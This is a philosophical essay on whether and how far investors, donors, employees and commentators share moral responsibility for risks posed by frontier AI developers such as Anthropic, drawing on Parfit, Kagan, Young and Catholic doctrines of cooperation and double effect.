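Condemnation needs the same scrutiny as praise. Several signatories run groups that campaign to pause AI development and would presumably have signed a similar statement about any leading developer, so their signatures are weak evidence about Anthropic in particular. Guillaume Verdon's signature is more surprising, because he founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all recognise the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good. Agreement among such different people is some evidence that the company has a problem, but they may disagree about what it is. An accelerationist is more likely to fear concentrated power than extinction, so we shouldn't assume that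 all 1,000 signatories think Anthropic might kill everyone.

Critics have long distrusted Anthropic's brand for different reasons. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, had already accused the company of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety". She thought it had worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm that chatbots do now.

Anthropic had answered similar accusations before the statement appeared. After Coxon's resignation, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. The claim about safeguards is mostly a comparison with other developers, so it could be true even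 if the signatories are right.

On lobbying, Cimino said that the draft bill merely put ideas Anthropic had advocated for months into legislative language, and left out some things the company eventually wants in law. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it wants. By early December, Dario Amodei had published a second essay on pacing AI development. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that the essay set out five things AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had taken without waiting for its rivals. Those steps are a better answer than the claim about safeguards, because outsiders can check over time whether the company keeps to them.

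### Whether true praise can be complicit

You can be complicit in a wrong even if everything you say is true. If a gang asks you who the best safecracker in town is and you answer correctly, you have helped with the robbery. Lepora and Goodin's minimum standard for complicity is that you knew, or should have known, that you were contributing to a wrong. If a developer is acting wrongly by training its next model, an adviser who truthfully tells a brilliant engineer that it treats its staff well may be complicit in the same way.

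True praise can also mislead. An estate agent who praises a house's new roof and keeps quiet about its cracked foundations has told no lies, but the buyer would be right to feel cheated. Similarly, a commentator who reports every good thing Anthropic does and none of the bad will give readers a false picture of the company, even if each report is accurate.

People can sometimes reasonably praise a company that is doing wrong. Critics who never admit that it did something well soon lose credibility, because listeners learn that they would have complained anyway. What the praise encourages matters more than whether the company is doing wrong. Thanking a developer for publishing its mistakes makes it slightly more likely to publish the next ones, whereas telling investors that it can be trusted with superintelligence helps it build superintelligence.

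### Silence and disclaimers

Most people have never said anything about Anthropic, and their silence is not an endorsement. Silence is evidence of a person's opinion only when listeners expect that person to speak. In the earlier example, the speaker praises 90 per cent of safe companies and 60 per cent of unsafe ones. If that speaker says nothing about a company, the listener's estimate of the chance that it is safe falls to 20 per cent. A critic's silence has the opposite effect. If someone denounces every reckless developer except one, people will reasonably assume that this one is better, though the critic may have another reason for staying silent, such as fear of losing funding.

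Silence is harder to defend for someone whose past praise still influences people. Suppose an adviser recommends a company to 40 people and then learns that it misled her about its safety tests. If she says nothing, her recommendation will keep persuading anyone who remembers it.

Employees can speak up too. After Coxon resigned, two of his former colleagues publicly backed some of what he had said. Fortune reported that one of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Readers could not reasonably take this as an endorsement of the whole enterprise. Such frankness may still improve a company's reputation, since people tend to trust an employer that lets its staff say alarming things. They may be right to trust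 its honesty a little more, but that honesty does not make up for the missing plan.

Some supporters try to limit what their support implies. Joe Carlsmith, for example, published his reservations about Anthropic when he joined it. Such disclaimers work only on people who see them. 80,000 Hours explained in its FAQ that some jobs on its board were there to build skills and connections. But in an informal Twitter poll of effective altruists, 55 per cent of 140 voters said they hadn't known that the board mixed these jobs with directly useful ones, and that they thought this was important. The poll was small and open to anyone who saw it, but its voters should have known the board unusually well. The person who ran the poll wrote in September 2023 that changes to the board had mostly solved the problem, but decided in August 2026 that the board was misleading again.

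A warning should therefore appear wherever the endorsement does. A job board could state its doubts about a company in each of that company's listings, just above the application button. The warning should be specific, because a general note that listings are not endorsements gives readers nothing to act on. It could say, for example, "we think this company may be making a catastrophe more likely, and we list this job because it protects models from theft".

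Even a perfect disclaimer corrects only what people believe about the speaker's opinion. If the engineer reads the warning, applies anyway and spends five years making models more powerful, the company gains as good an engineer as it would have without the warning. The board has treated her fairly because she made an informed choice, but the people her work endangers never saw the listing.

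## Whether one supporter makes a difference, and how responsibility is shared

The job board might also reply that the company would have filled the post anyway. Supporters of every kind say something similar. An investor points out that more people wanted the shares than could buy them, and an engineer points out that hundreds of others applied for her job. They say they changed nothing, because someone else would have done the same thing if they had refused.

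People who say this can mean three different things:

- My help is too small to matter.
- The harm would happen anyway, because somebody else would supply the same help.
- A worse person would take my place.

A supporter can give a lot of help and still be replaceable, meaning someone else would have given the same support. An investor who puts up half of a company's first funding round is entirely replaceable if ten others were waiting to do so. A retired teacher who sends a developer $50 gives almost nothing, but probably nobody else would have sent it. The claim that a worse person would otherwise take the supporter's place conflicts with the claims that the supporter's help is too small to matter and that someone else would have given the same help, because keeping out somebody worse does change something.

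### Help that is too small to matter

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Every day, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference that any single turn makes, but ends up in severe pain. Later, the torturers reorganise so that each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought that each of these "Harmless Torturers" acts just as wrongly as before. He is surely right, because otherwise the torturers could have made their actions innocent just by dividing the work differently.

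Parfit offered two explanations. One is that tiny harms add up. If you drive to work instead of taking the bus and delay a thousand other people by two seconds each, you have delayed them by more than half an hour in total, though none of them will notice. The other is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Parfit preferred to rely on the second explanation, because many people doubt that a pain can get worse without anyone feeling it.

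Parfit also considered a day when only one torturer works. The victims are already in pain from natural causes, and he presses the button once, which makes no difference that they can feel. Parfit was inclined to think this act wrong too, but knew many people who disagreed. Someone who works for an AI developer has thousands of colleagues, so they can't claim to be like the torturer who works alone.

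Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argued that the Harmless Torturers could not exist as Parfit described them. Suppose we ask a victim after every turn of the switch whether he is in pain. He says "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, so his answer must change after one of the turns. Whoever makes that turn makes a difference the victim can feel, and every torturer risks being that person.

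Kagan thought that many real cases depend on thresholds of this sort. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens farms raise, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. For a customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold, the expected effect of buying a chicken is:

1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken

A small chance of triggering a large harm can therefore be as bad as certainly causing an average share of it. Kagan adds that if 67 people buy chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates, just as he would have if only 66 had come. So none of the 67 made a difference, not even the person who bought the fiftieth chicken. But customers can't know the day's total in advance, so each still has a one-in-25 chance of making a difference.

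Parfit made a similar point about elections. One vote in a large, closely fought American state might have a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding who becomes president, but a public-spirited person could still have good reason to vote, because the result would affect about 200 million Americans at the time he wrote. He thought we may usually ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million.

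The stakes in AI are higher still. The developer in the earlier example raised the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which came to 8 million expected deaths. If it had 5,300 employees, as Anthropic does, the average for each would be:

8,000,000 ÷ 5,300 ≈ 1,500 expected deaths

That is large enough to matter. If the developer instead lowered the risk by 0.1 points, the average employee would save about 1,500 lives. Safety researchers often join a developer because they hope one person's work can affect billions of people, so they can't also say that any harm they do is too small to count.

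However, one person's effect may be far from the average. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) describes Richard, who makes paper T-shirts in his basement. He prints 20,000 a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Given his sales history, he is extremely unlikely to sell exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero. It would be one extra shirt if each sale had a one-in-5,000 chance of triggering the 5,000 extra. Richard's unsold stock acts as a buffer between customers and production, and Budolfson argues that real supply chains have reliable buffers too. For example, supermarkets sell off meat that goes out of date, and many ranchers raise as many cattle as they can afford to feed, regardless of small changes in the price of beef.

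Kagan and Budolfson disagree less than they seem to. Kagan accepts that a customer with special information may do nothing wrong by buying a chicken. In his example, the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption call to say that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. Budolfson in effect thinks that we often have a rougher version of this information. But buffers can also change. Richard is unusual in printing 20,000 shirts no matter how few he sells, whereas a supermarket that keeps selling less meat will eventually order less.

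*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) answers Budolfson differently, arguing that the best reasons for an individual not to bother are usually also reasons for a group of like-minded people not to bother. If the buffers are so large that a boycott by 10,000 people would achieve nothing, it is a waste of time for all of them, so there is no conflict between what each should do and what they should do together.

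An AI developer probably has less of a buffer against changes in funding than Richard has against changes in demand. It can always use more computing power, so an extra $10 million may well buy roughly $10 million worth, unless chips are so scarce that the money mostly bids up their price. Paying for a $20 subscription is more like buying a T-shirt, because no executive will plan a smaller model over one cancellation. But knowing more about a company can also raise our estimate of a supporter's effect. An investor whose cheque rescues a failing start-up has far more effect than the average investor.

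Some help might count even if it has no real chance of being decisive. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, points out that people who vote in a large election often think of their vote as making some progress towards the result they want, without imagining that the candidate will win or lose by one vote. Nefsky thinks they are right, and that an act can help to bring something about without making the difference. Roughly, an act can help if the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. If a water cart for thirsty men is half empty, pouring in your pint may help them, even if none of them would notice its absence. If the cart is already full, as in one of Parfit's cases, your pint spills over the side.

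*What Is the Point of Helping?* raises a natural worry about Nefsky's view. If the thirsty men will suffer exactly as much with or without your pint of water, it is hard to see what good your help does them. Nefsky's account describes how people think about joint efforts, but anyone who cares only about results is unlikely to accept it.

Nefsky also doubts that appealing to participation avoids the problem, as Christopher Kutz does when he holds people accountable for intentionally doing their part in what a group does. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), Nefsky objects that if adding your pint is useless, it is unclear why it counts as doing your part. If it counts because it expresses solidarity with the thirsty men, you could express that just as well by holding up a banner and keeping the water. This is a good objection to participation as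 a reason to act, but a weaker one to Kutz's verdict on the Dresden airmen, because Nefsky is asking how people can have reason to prevent a future harm, not how they should feel about a past one.

Nefsky concludes that our duties in these cases are usually flexible. We ought to skip enough flights and drives, but no particular trip has to be wrong. The same could be true of a customer who occasionally uses a developer's model. An engineer who signs up for five years, or a donor who gives $30 million at once, has much less room to make up for that decision with other choices.

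### Harm that would happen anyway

Investors and engineers more often say that they are replaceable than that their help is tiny. Philosophers call cases of replaceability pre-emption, because one person's act takes the place of another that would have had the same result. Venkatesh, in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, notes that much of the recent debate has instead been about whether an act's effects can be too small to matter.

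Parfit imagined two people shooting him at once, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changed whether he died, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to acquit them both. Parfit concluded that each acts wrongly because they kill him together.

It can still matter that a harm was coming anyway. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, but Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. If Y would have killed him even without the poison, Y is as much a murderer as X. But suppose that Y acts only because the man is already doomed, and that killing him is the only way to save someone else. Parfit thought that Y then does the right thing and that X is the only murderer. As with Gardner's lender of burglar's tools, the fact that the harm was coming anyway helps justify Y's act only if it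 is why Y was willing to act and the act prevents something worse.

The same test distinguishes between two investors who both say that others would have supplied the money. One wanted the profits and would have invested even if nobody else would have. The other invested only because the company was certain to get the money anyway, and used the shares to press for safer practices. Only the second may have a defence, but only if the pressure was likely to work.

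### How much a $30 million grant adds

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI shows how we might measure replaceability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that other donors would have supplied 80 per cent of the $30 million if Open Philanthropy had refused. The grant's net addition to OpenAI's budget is then:

$30 million × (1 − 0.8) = $6 million

At 50 per cent the net addition would be $15 million, and at 95 per cent, $1.5 million. It is hard to see how a donor in 2017 could have worked out which of these figures was closest. OpenAI had other major sources of money, but its existing donors might already have been giving as much as they wanted. Asking OpenAI wouldn't have settled the question, because a charity can only guess what people will give and may be tempted to tell a nervous donor whatever will reassure them.

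The 80 per cent is also ambiguous. It could mean that other donors would certainly have given $24 million, or that there was an 80 per cent chance of someone giving all $30 million and a 20 per cent chance of nobody giving anything. The average is $24 million either way, but in the second case the grant would have made either no difference to the budget or a $30 million difference. And if the replacement money had arrived a year late, the grant would have brought a year of OpenAI's research forward.

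A grant can add more than its own size. Some critics thought OpenAI mainly gained a respected funder's endorsement. If that endorsement persuaded others to give an extra $10 million, the net addition was $16 million. Donors who were no longer needed kept their money and may have spent it elsewhere. If they gave all $24 million to another AI developer, the industry gained the full $30 million.

Open Philanthropy's best argument is that, without its $30 million grant, another donor might have given OpenAI $24 million without asking for a board seat, or might have filled the seat with somebody who cared less about safety. Open Philanthropy would then have gained a director's influence while adding only $6 million to OpenAI's budget. But a developer that can easily replace a donor has less need to listen to that donor's director.

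The net figure is useful for deciding whether to give, but it is a poor measure of responsibility afterwards. Suppose five donors are each willing to give a developer the whole $30 million. Whoever gives it has a net effect of zero, because another donor would have given it instead. But if all five refused, the developer would get nothing. Judging the donors only by their separate effects would therefore imply that nobody was responsible for funding the developer.

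Replaceability works similarly for jobs. An engineer contributes the difference between her work and that of the person the company would otherwise have hired. If the company had a hundred good applicants for one post, that difference may be very small. If it hires everyone who is good enough, her refusal leaves it one engineer short. If she takes a job that would otherwise have gone to a runner-up, that person may go to another developer, in which case she has indirectly helped that company too.

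### A worse person would take my place

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who can take a job in weapons research that will otherwise go to a more zealous colleague. Many people who work for AI developers describe their choice in much the same way.

Whether a replacement would be worse depends on the job. A careless replacement would be worse in a job that involves deciding whether a model is safe to release. If the job is making models more powerful, a careless but mediocre replacement might be better, because the work would go more slowly. A brilliant engineer could easily do more to bring about human extinction than a mediocre one, even if only the brilliant one worries about it.

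Most applicants also know very little about who would get the job instead. The runner-up for a safety job probably cares about safety, since such jobs tend to attract people who do. Applicants can easily underestimate a stranger's conscience, and if each believes that the others are less principled, most of them are wrong.

The claim is more convincing when a supporter can point to specific things that the replacement would not have done. A director who twice persuaded the board to delay a dangerous release has better evidence than one who says their presence improves the atmosphere. If the claim is true, the supporter made things better than they would otherwise have been. Whether this justifies helping a dangerous project depends on how much better things were and how much harm the help did.

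### "If we don't build it, our rivals will"

Developers use the same defence, saying that if one company stopped, the others would build superintelligence anyway. This is quite plausible, since several companies are close to the frontier, but it doesn't follow that stopping would change nothing.

Suppose that one company's withdrawal would delay superintelligence by three months, and that each extra month of safety work would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The delay would cut the risk by 0.3 points, preventing 24 million expected deaths. On Nick Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 15 million people would die of ordinary causes during those three months. Even if superintelligence could have saved them all, the withdrawal would prevent about 9 million deaths on balance. These numbers are invented, apart from the daily death rate, and less favourable ones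 would reverse the result. But a company that says its rivals would build the technology anyway should also say how much later they would build it, and how much more or less safely.

Each developer in a race can also say that the others would carry on without it. This may be true of each one, as it was of each of the five donors, but if all the developers stopped, the race would end. The developers are therefore like the two people who shoot Parfit in his example. Each may be right that the result didn't depend on what it did, but together they would still have brought it about.

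This does not mean that each company ought to stop on its own, which might achieve little. Parfit thought that people in this position should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better by acting together, and should persuade the group to do so if they can. A developer that justifies its work by appealing to the race should therefore try hard to end the race, for example by offering to stop if its rivals do and by supporting laws that would bind them all.

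The offer would also test the developer's sincerity. Someone who builds superintelligence only because rivals are going to build it should be glad to stop when they stop. The same test separates the Y who acted because the man was doomed from the Y who would have killed him anyway. If two developers are both sincere and can verify what the other is doing, they can easily agree to stop. In practice there are more than two, some of them are in different countries, and verification is hard. Given these obstacles, a developer might reasonably say that it tried to reach an agreement and failed, but it would still have had to try.

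Sweatshop owners make a similar plea. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) describes them as saying they cannot afford to raise wages or improve ventilation because competitors would undercut them. Some are probably telling the truth. A common argument for labour laws is that they let decent employers treat workers well without losing business to worse ones. An owner who pleads competition while lobbying against such laws loses much of our sympathy, and so does an AI developer who pleads competition while lobbying against AI regulation.

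If rivals would produce the same result at the same time, as some supporters argue in a developer's defence, then helping that developer achieves nothing either. Supporters who want credit for backing the careful company must believe that their support changes the outcome, so they must accept that it could make the outcome worse.

### Whether blame shrinks in a crowd

Parfit's rescue missions show what is wrong with the common view that each person is less to blame the more people are involved. A hundred miners are trapped underground, and four people can save them by standing together on a platform that works as a counterweight. Nobody else can help, and if any of the four leaves, all the miners die. If the lives saved are divided equally, each rescuer is credited with 25. A rescuer who could save 50 people elsewhere would then seem to do more good by leaving, but the hundred miners would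 die. Parfit concluded that each of the four saves all hundred miners, with the help of the others.

We should treat harm the same way. If four people have to turn their keys together to release a poison that kills a hundred, each of them has helped to kill a hundred people, not 25. Otherwise, a gang could reduce each member's guilt by recruiting more members. Compensation is different because the victim's loss is a fixed amount. If two arsonists burn down a $400,000 house, each can pay the owner half, but each is still more than half as guilty as someone who burned it down alone.

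However, it would be absurd to blame every contributor as much as the people in charge. A caterer at an AI company is not as responsible for a catastrophe as the executive who ordered the release of the model. The best view is that each person's blame depends on what they did, knew and wanted, and does not shrink because others are also to blame. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, for example, the investor, researcher, adviser and blogger each got a separate score, and adding a fifth supporter would not have lowered the other four.

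### The problem of many hands

It can be hard to say who did what inside a large organisation. Suppose a developer releases a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, and those who contributed can each blame somebody else. A tester noticed an odd result but had no time to follow it up. A manager had shortened the testing period because a rival was about to release its own model. The chief executive approved the release after reading a summary that left out the odd result. A large investor had been pressing for faster growth.

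The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which deals with governments. He rejected two common answers. The first holds whoever is at the top responsible, but the chief executive may not have known about the odd result. The second holds the whole organisation responsible, which leaves open what the tester or the manager is responsible for. Thompson preferred to judge each person by whether they contributed to the outcome and whether they did so knowingly and freely. On that approach, the manager who shortened the testing for commercial reasons probably bears the most responsibility. The investor bears some too, even though they had never heard of the test.

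Braham and van Hees distinguish between responsibility voids and fragmented responsibility. In a responsibility void, nobody is responsible for the outcome. This could happen if three teams each did careful work and the danger came from an interaction between their parts that none of them could have foreseen. Responsibility is fragmented when people are responsible for different features of what happened. For example, a tester might be responsible for missing a warning, and a manager for rushing the schedule. Someone deciding whether to join a developer can look for both problems beforehand by asking who has the authority to stop a release and whether warnings reach that person.

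### Young's forward-looking responsibility

Young was more interested in who should put things right than in who was to blame. Her main example was the clothing industry. A shopper in Chicago who buys a shirt made in a sweatshop hasn't beaten or underpaid anybody, and may be many contracts away from the person who did. One American retailer, J.C. Penney, bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. It seems wrong to blame the shopper for the conditions in those factories, but also wrong to say they have nothing to do with her.

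In Young's view, everyone who contributes to an unjust system shares a responsibility to change it, even if nobody can trace a particular harm to them. This responsibility is mainly about the future, and they can meet it only by acting with others. It doesn't replace blame. A factory boss who has workers beaten is still guilty, but punishing him won't change the system that keeps producing bosses like him. Young also thought that accusing people often makes them defensive, and they look for someone else to accuse.

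This is useful advice for persuading AI supporters to change something. But a developer's closest allies could also use it to avoid blame by presenting every decision as the product of a system. The clothing industry has thousands of scattered firms, whereas a few identifiable people decide whether to train the next frontier model. In *Two forms of responsibility*, Beck (2020) agrees with Young that structural injustice calls for a new idea of responsibility, but rejects several of the assumptions behind her distinction between that responsibility and blame. At least in AI, the two overlap. The more a supporter knew and the closer they were to the decisions, the more reason we have to blame them as well as ask for their help.

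Young did not think that everyone has to do the same amount. The version of her essay published in 2006 adds ways for people to work out what they should do, based on their power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Here is how these might apply to a funder who gave a developer $30 million and knows its directors, and to an engineer two years out of university who works there:

| Ground | Large funder | Junior employee |
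|---|---|---|
| **Power** to influence the process | Can question directors directly, offer or refuse more money, and pay for independent research | Cannot stop a release, but can raise problems that outsiders would never see |
| **Privilege**, or how much the person benefits and can afford to give up | Could lose the whole investment and stay rich | May depend on the salary, and perhaps on the employer for a visa |
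| **Interest** in changing things | Would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, but may profit if the company grows | The same, with fewer shares and probably more years of life to lose |
| **Collective ability**, or access to groups that can act together | Knows other donors and shareholders | Works every day with hundreds of people who could act together |

The funder has more power and more to spare, so should do more and take greater risks. It would be unreasonable to expect the engineer to give up her income over a problem that the funder could fix with a phone call. In Young's example, sweatshop workers have the strongest interest in ending sweatshops. The funder's and the engineer's interests differ much less, because extinction would kill them both.

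The engineer is strongest in collective ability, meaning what she can do together with her colleagues. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. They were not campaigning for safety. Almost any one of them would have been easy to replace, but no company can replace nearly all of its staff at once. A junior employee who thinks she can't change anything may be right about what she can do alone, and she should find out how many of her colleagues think the same.

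## Whether good intentions excuse

Many people who work on safety at a frontier AI developer joined because they feared what its models might do. If a critic calls them complicit, they can reply that they want to prevent what the critic fears. Carlsmith thought this reply settled little, and wrote that "for all the good intentions" of Anthropic's leaders and staff, everyone who works there should face the danger the company poses.

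Almost everyone else involved could also reply that they don't want a catastrophe. Even the executive who orders a dangerous model hopes it will turn out well. If the developer's wrong is gambling with other people's lives, a supporter who wants the gamble to go ahead shares the developer's aim, whatever result they hope for. Similarly, a passenger who urges a drunk friend to drive him home wants the drive even though he doesn't want a crash. Some worried supporters do want the company to keep building, because they want a careful company to develop advanced AI first.

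### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic theologians have classified helpers by their intentions for centuries, often to advise servants and tradesmen whose work involved them in other people's sins. They hold that helping a wrongdoer while sharing the wrongdoer's aim (formal cooperation) is always wrong, but that helping without sharing it (material cooperation) may be permissible.

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Moral Reflections on Vaccines Prepared from Cells Derived from Aborted Human Fetuses* (2006) grades material cooperation by how closely the helper is involved in the wrongful act. Cooperation is immediate if the helper takes part in the act itself, and mediate if they only supply tools or conditions for it. Mediate cooperation is proximate or remote, depending on how far it is from the act in time or in the chain of causes.

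In a standard example from the seventeenth century, a servant helps his master to climb through a window to rape a young woman. Suppose that four servants know of the plan:

- One hopes the master will succeed and keeps watch for him. This is formal cooperation.
- One is appalled, but obeys an order to hold the woman down. This is immediate material cooperation.
- One dislikes the plan, but fetches the ladder. This is mediate and proximate.
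- One mended the ladder a month ago, suspecting what it was for. This is mediate and remote.

In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that a servant who helps his master reach a woman to rape her, by lending his shoulders or carrying the ladder, commits no mortal sin if he fears ill treatment, angry looks or dismissal. The simplest explanation is that the servant's reason was far too weak, since losing a job is far less serious than being raped. Flannery (2021), in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, gives a different explanation, drawing on the eighteenth-century theologian Alphonsus Liguori. On this reading, a helper who strengthens the wrongdoer's will to do wrong cooperates formally, even without sharing the aim.

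Flannery imagines a medical student who opposes abortion but hands instruments to the doctor performing one, for fear of failing an internship. The student's actions make sense only as part of the operation, so Flannery counts them as formal cooperation. A receptionist who keeps people out of the room, as he would during any procedure, cooperates only materially, but his cooperation becomes formal if he is committed to the abortion. One can use these categories without sharing the Church's view of abortion.

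Theologians disagree about which acts count as formal cooperation. Liguori thought that a servant who carried love letters to his master's mistress cooperated formally, but *The Principle of Cooperation* (Keenan and Kopfensteiner, 1995) treats carrying letters as a neutral act. The American bishops' *Ethical and Religious Directives for Catholic Health Care Services* (2025) count directly taking part in a wrong, authorizing it, or actively defending it as formal cooperation, even when the helper does so only as a means to some other end. By this standard, a blogger who defends a reckless release would cooperate formally, however much he wants AI to be safe.

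Material cooperation needs a proportionate reason. The bishops consider whether the helper's own act is good or neutral, how much it contributes, how serious the wrong is, and what the helper protects by cooperating. The Pontifical Academy for Life applied this reasoning to vaccines grown in cells descended from those of fetuses aborted in the 1960s. One protects against rubella, which can badly damage a fetus if a pregnant woman catches it. An American epidemic in 1964 led to 20,000 cases of congenital rubella.

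The Pontifical Academy for Life concluded that parents could use such a vaccine temporarily if they had no alternative and refusing it would put people's health in considerable danger. But they also had to press for vaccines made in other ways. By the same reasoning, someone who helps the least bad AI developer because no safe one exists should also work for something better, such as a law that slows all developers down.

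### Three employees on the scale

Suppose again that a developer is wrongly putting everyone at serious risk by training ever more powerful models. It employs a safety researcher, a sales engineer and a pretraining researcher, none of whom wants anyone to be hurt.

The safety researcher tests finished models for dangerous abilities. Her cooperation is material, because she would be glad if her tests stopped a release, and mediate, because the work itself is good. It is also proximate, because the company relies on her tests to decide what to release. She therefore needs a strong reason to cooperate, and she may have one if the company acts on bad results.

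A safety researcher's position changes if her work goes into the product. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies build and sell more capable ones. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways, but also makes it something customers will pay for. A researcher who does this is helping to build the product, which brings her much closer to immediate cooperation.

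The sales engineer helps banks and hospitals connect the model to their computer systems. He is further from the training of the next model, since his sales only help pay for it. If he does the job for the salary, his cooperation is material and fairly remote. If he does it because he wants the company to win the race, he resembles the committed receptionist. Even without that aim, his help may be harder to justify than the safety researcher's. Flannery allows that a receptionist might have a good enough reason if he is his family's only earner and can't find other work, but a sales engineer with AI experience can probably work somewhere else.

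Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The pretraining researcher is therefore helping to carry out the act that is supposed to be wrong. The *Reflections on Vaccines* would classify her work as immediate cooperation, and the bishops' directives would classify it as formal cooperation, even if she took the job to gain influence over safety. The NCBC's *Principle of Cooperation in Evil*, a Catholic training document, counts cooperation as immediate only if the act could not happen without it. Her work might not meet that definition, because the company could manage without her, though not without her whole team.

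Catholic authorities forbid all immediate cooperation in grave attacks on human life, but that ban doesn't automatically extend to someone who supports a risky AI developer. The ban is meant for acts, such as euthanasia, that they consider wrong in all circumstances. Risking lives is sometimes right, as when firefighters burn land to save a town. We have to show that the developer's risk-taking is unjustified before the supporter's close involvement counts against her.

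The scale is less helpful for judging a customer with a $20 subscription. According to Farrell, the Christian ethicist Albino Barrera finds the principle of cooperation inadequate for markets, where a great many people each add a little to a harm that nobody organized.

### Funding safety research that also speeds up the models

The doctrine of double effect is a related Catholic idea, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. It concerns an act that has both a good effect and a bad one. Suppose a donor gives a developer $10 million for safety research. The research succeeds, but it also makes the company's models more reliable and easier to sell, and the extra sales pay for the company to build a more powerful model several months sooner.

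The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a 1949 version by Joseph Mangan with four conditions, all of which the donor must meet:

1. The act must be good or neutral in itself. Paying for safety research is.
2. The person must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The donor passes if they would be just as pleased with research that sped nothing up.
3. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. The donor passes if the research would be just as useful without the faster models.
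4. There must be a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect. The research must be valuable enough to make up for the lost time, which it won't be if the company would have done it anyway.

The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people must also try to reduce the harm they foresee, even when this requires some sacrifice. If a university could do the same research without speeding up any company's models, the donor should fund the university, even if that costs more.

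Many supporters will have trouble meeting the third condition. Like Carlsmith, they back a careful developer partly because of its influence at the frontier. A donor who relies on this argument needs the company to stay in front, so faster models are part of the donor's plan.

One way to test whether the speed-up is a side effect is to imagine that the research succeeds but the company falls two years behind its rivals. A donor who wanted a method that any company could use would still have got it, but one who wanted to put a careful company in charge would think the plan had failed. The second donor therefore cannot call the speed-up a side effect.

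The donor could reply that only the company's lead, not the danger its models pose, is a means to safety. The danger itself makes nobody safer, and the company would have just as much influence if its powerful models were harmless. This reply faces what philosophers call the problem of closeness. Someone who pushes a stranger out of an overloaded lifeboat could likewise claim that he meant only to lighten the boat, but few of us would accept that.

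The reply is better in the donor's case, because a powerful model might be safe, whereas a stranger thrown into the open sea will drown. Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine also favours the donor. Quinn asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims because their involvement serves the agent's purpose. Someone who pushes a person in front of a trolley to stop it does this. An AI developer puts eight billion people in danger, but it doesn't need them to be.

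So the donor can probably say truthfully that the danger is a side effect, but must still justify the speed-up as something they chose. We should also be wary of our own opinions about what a donor intended, because Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Anthropic's critics and admirers will probably describe the same speed-up differently for that reason.

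A donor who calls the danger a side effect still has to show that the research is worth that danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she intends only to relieve the pain.

### Whether intentions affect what we may do

McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009) reports that until about forty years earlier, moral philosophers mostly agreed that a person's intention can affect whether an act is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought this was a mistake. Holton's *Moral resolutions, temptation, and the doctrine of double effect* quotes her example of a doctor who asks whether the law allows an injection that will relieve a patient's pain but also kill the patient. Thomson thought the answer should depend on the patient's condition and wishes, and that it would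 be absurd to say it depends on the doctor's intention.

T. M. Scanlon developed the objection in *Intention and Permissibility* (Scanlon and Dancy). He imagines a commander who asks the prime minister whether a raid on a munitions factory would be permissible, even though it will kill civilians nearby. The prime minister should ask how important the factory is and how many people will die, not what the commander will be hoping for during the raid. Bombing civilians to frighten a country into surrender is wrong because frightening people does not justify killing them, whatever the pilots intend.

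Scanlon thinks people confuse two questions. When we decide what to do, we ask which reasons count for and against an act. When we criticize someone afterwards, we ask how they responded to those reasons. A doctor who hates her patient and enjoys giving the fatal injection is a worse person than one who gives it out of pity. But if the injection is permissible, the patient shouldn't have to wait for a doctor with better motives.

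Two investors who send a reckless developer the same sum on the same terms put people in equal danger. If Scanlon is right, either both act permissibly or both act wrongly, even if one wants to save humanity and the other wants to get rich.

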